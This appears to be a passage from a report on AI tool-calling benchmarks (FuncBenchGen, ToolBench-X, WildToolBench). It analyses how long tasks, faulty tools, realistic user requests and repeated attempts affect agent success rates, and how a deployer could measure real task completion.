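| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Length alone accounts for much of this decline. A model that completes five calls 72.5% of the time would complete ten 53% of the time (0.725²) and twenty 28% of the time (0.725⁴) if each further group of five were no harder. GPT-5 did worse than that, so longer tasks also made each call less reliable. Its success rate per call works out to about 94% in the shortest tasks and 91% in the others, so a check on single calls would show a difference of about 3 points.

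Nearly all the errors would have passed a format check. GPT-5 made 6,054 faulty calls, and none of them named a function that didn't exist or had the wrong number of arguments. In 80% of them, the model used a value it hadn't yet obtained, and in the rest it used a wrong value. An execution check would have accepted these calls too, because the functions return a plausible but incorrect number when given wrong values, much as live services can fail silently.

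On a set of five-call tasks in FuncBenchGen, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3% when each function also returned a list of all the values found so far, even though the model had already seen every value. FuncBenchGen deliberately removes the informative names and descriptions that real tools have, so its scores shouldn't be read as success rates for ordinary work.

### Unreliable tools

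ToolBench-X, introduced in *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), instead keeps the tasks the same and changes the conditions. It has 1,106 tasks, most of which need about four tools. Software introduces a fault into each task but always leaves a way to reach the right answer, such as trying again or using another tool. A model succeeds if the recorded result or its final reply contains the correct answer. This rule matched human judgement in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

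The table averages the scores of the twelve models that Tian and colleagues tested in the first half of 2026. The examples apply each fault to the calendar.

| Fault | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The result has an unexpected form | A duration comes back as "30 min" inside another field | 58% |
| The documentation is out of date | The tool now calls `start_time` something else | 42% |
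| The tool fails to run | The calendar times out | 33% |
| Sources disagree | Two calendars give different times | 32% |
| The call changes on its way to the tool | The duration goes missing | 26% |

The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%.

To measure how much the faults lowered scores, Tian and colleagues also ran five models on 200 of the tasks with working tools. The models scored 35 to 50 points higher. Since the tasks and the scoring rule were the same, this difference comes from the changed conditions.

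The models usually reacted to a fault, most often by calling the same tool again, but the reaction often didn't suit the problem. When Tian and colleagues told a model what was wrong after it had failed, its score rose by 26 to 36 points. Ten more rounds without that information added only 4 to 12 points. So the main difficulty was recognising the fault, and a model gets little practice at this if it trains on simulated tools that always work as documented. Both forms of help began only after the model had failed, and a deployed agent often gets no signal that it has failed.

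The drop should be smaller in ordinary use, because every ToolBench-X task contains a fault. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks with working tools and 45% with faulty ones. If one request in twenty involves a fault, the model solves 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 45% = 87.75% overall. To predict the effect on users, a developer would need to know how often each fault occurs in the real service, and can't learn that from simulated faults.

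### Requests modelled on real users

In WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues changed the requests to resemble those of real users. They studied user logs and found that people combine several simple requests in one message, leave out what they have said before, and switch between tasks, questions and small talk. A user who has asked about the weather in Beijing will follow up with "How about Shanghai?" Language models drafted 256 conversations with these features, using about 1,600 public APIs, and human experts rewrote the messages and corrected the tool calls.

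Each conversation contains four tasks. A task might need a single tool call, several calls, a question to the user, or no tool. Software compares the model's calls with reference calls and accepts any order that respects the dependencies between them.

Yu and colleagues tested 57 models, the newest from 2025, and none got more than 15% of the conversations right. These scores are low mostly because a conversation counts as right only if all four of its tasks are correct. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 61.0% of the individual tasks right and 14.5% of the conversations. If the four tasks were independent, 61.0% accuracy on each would give about 14%. GPT-5 got 49.1% of the individual tasks right and 5.9% of the conversations, which is also close to the rate expected for independent tasks.

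On individual tasks, Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 95% right when no tool was needed, 57% when one call was enough, 52% when it had to ask a question and 40% when it needed several calls. Its accuracy fell from 78% on the first task of a conversation to 50% on the fourth, which relied more on information from earlier messages.

GPT-5 got fewer tasks right than the older GPT-4o (49.1% against 54.9%), even though it scored 96.7% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, where GPT-4o scored 25.1%. Redundant calls were GPT-5's most common error, at 32% of the total, and some of them may have been harmless lookups. It's hard to tell how much of this result comes from harder requests and how much from the check.

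Some of the lowest scores seem to come from faults in the test settings. Llama-3.3-70B got 3.5% of the single-call tasks right and none of the tasks with several calls, far below models a hundredth of its size. An incompatible template or parser, as in the cases described earlier, would produce this result. Yu and colleagues also limited the models they ran themselves to 512 tokens per output, which may have cut off the answers of some models that reason at length.

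### Repeated attempts

Even when a model's success rate is measured accurately, a user who makes several requests has a lower chance of seeing them all succeed. A model with a 90% chance of success on each of four independent attempts has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of succeeding on all four. This is often a fair approximation for a user with four different requests, as in WildToolBench's conversations.

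It's a poor one for the same request made four times, because some requests are much harder than others. Here are two models with an average success rate of 90%:

| How the successes are spread | Success on all four attempts |
|---|---|
| 90% on every request | 66% |
| 100% on nine requests in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

Real models lie in between, as the τ-Knowledge results in the first section showed. A higher pass^4 at the same average is only partly good news, because it means the failures are concentrated on particular requests, where trying again won't help. For example, an assistant that always invites the first Leo in the contacts will fail every time for a user who means a different Leo.

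Failures can also affect many users at once. If a service renames an argument, every call that depends on it may fail until someone repairs the schema, however often the model succeeded before. Benchmarks with fixed tools don't measure this.

### Evidence from deployed agents

None of these experiments observed a deployed agent working for its actual users. Yu and colleagues used real logs to learn how people phrase requests, but not to check whether an agent had carried them out. In the study of silent failures, the calls went to live services, but the researchers supplied the requests. The maintainers in METR's study judged code for real projects, but without the usual exchange in which an author can respond to a review.

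Developers most want to know how much training will improve a model in deployed use, but this gain has the least direct evidence. Yuan and colleagues' results make it plausible that well-verified training helps in new settings, and Zhan and colleagues' results show that a benchmark that is easy to run can badly mispredict how much it helps. Neither set of results shows how many more tasks a model completes for users with each point it gains on a check.

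A company that runs such an agent could measure this rate for its own service. It would randomly assign users to the old or new model and check whether the task was actually completed in a random sample of requests. With 200 requests for each model and a success rate near 75%, each estimate would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. That is enough to detect a gain as large as the one Yuan and colleagues report, but not a gain of 2 or 3 points. The company could then replay the failed requests with working tools to see how many of the failures came from the conditions and how many from the model.
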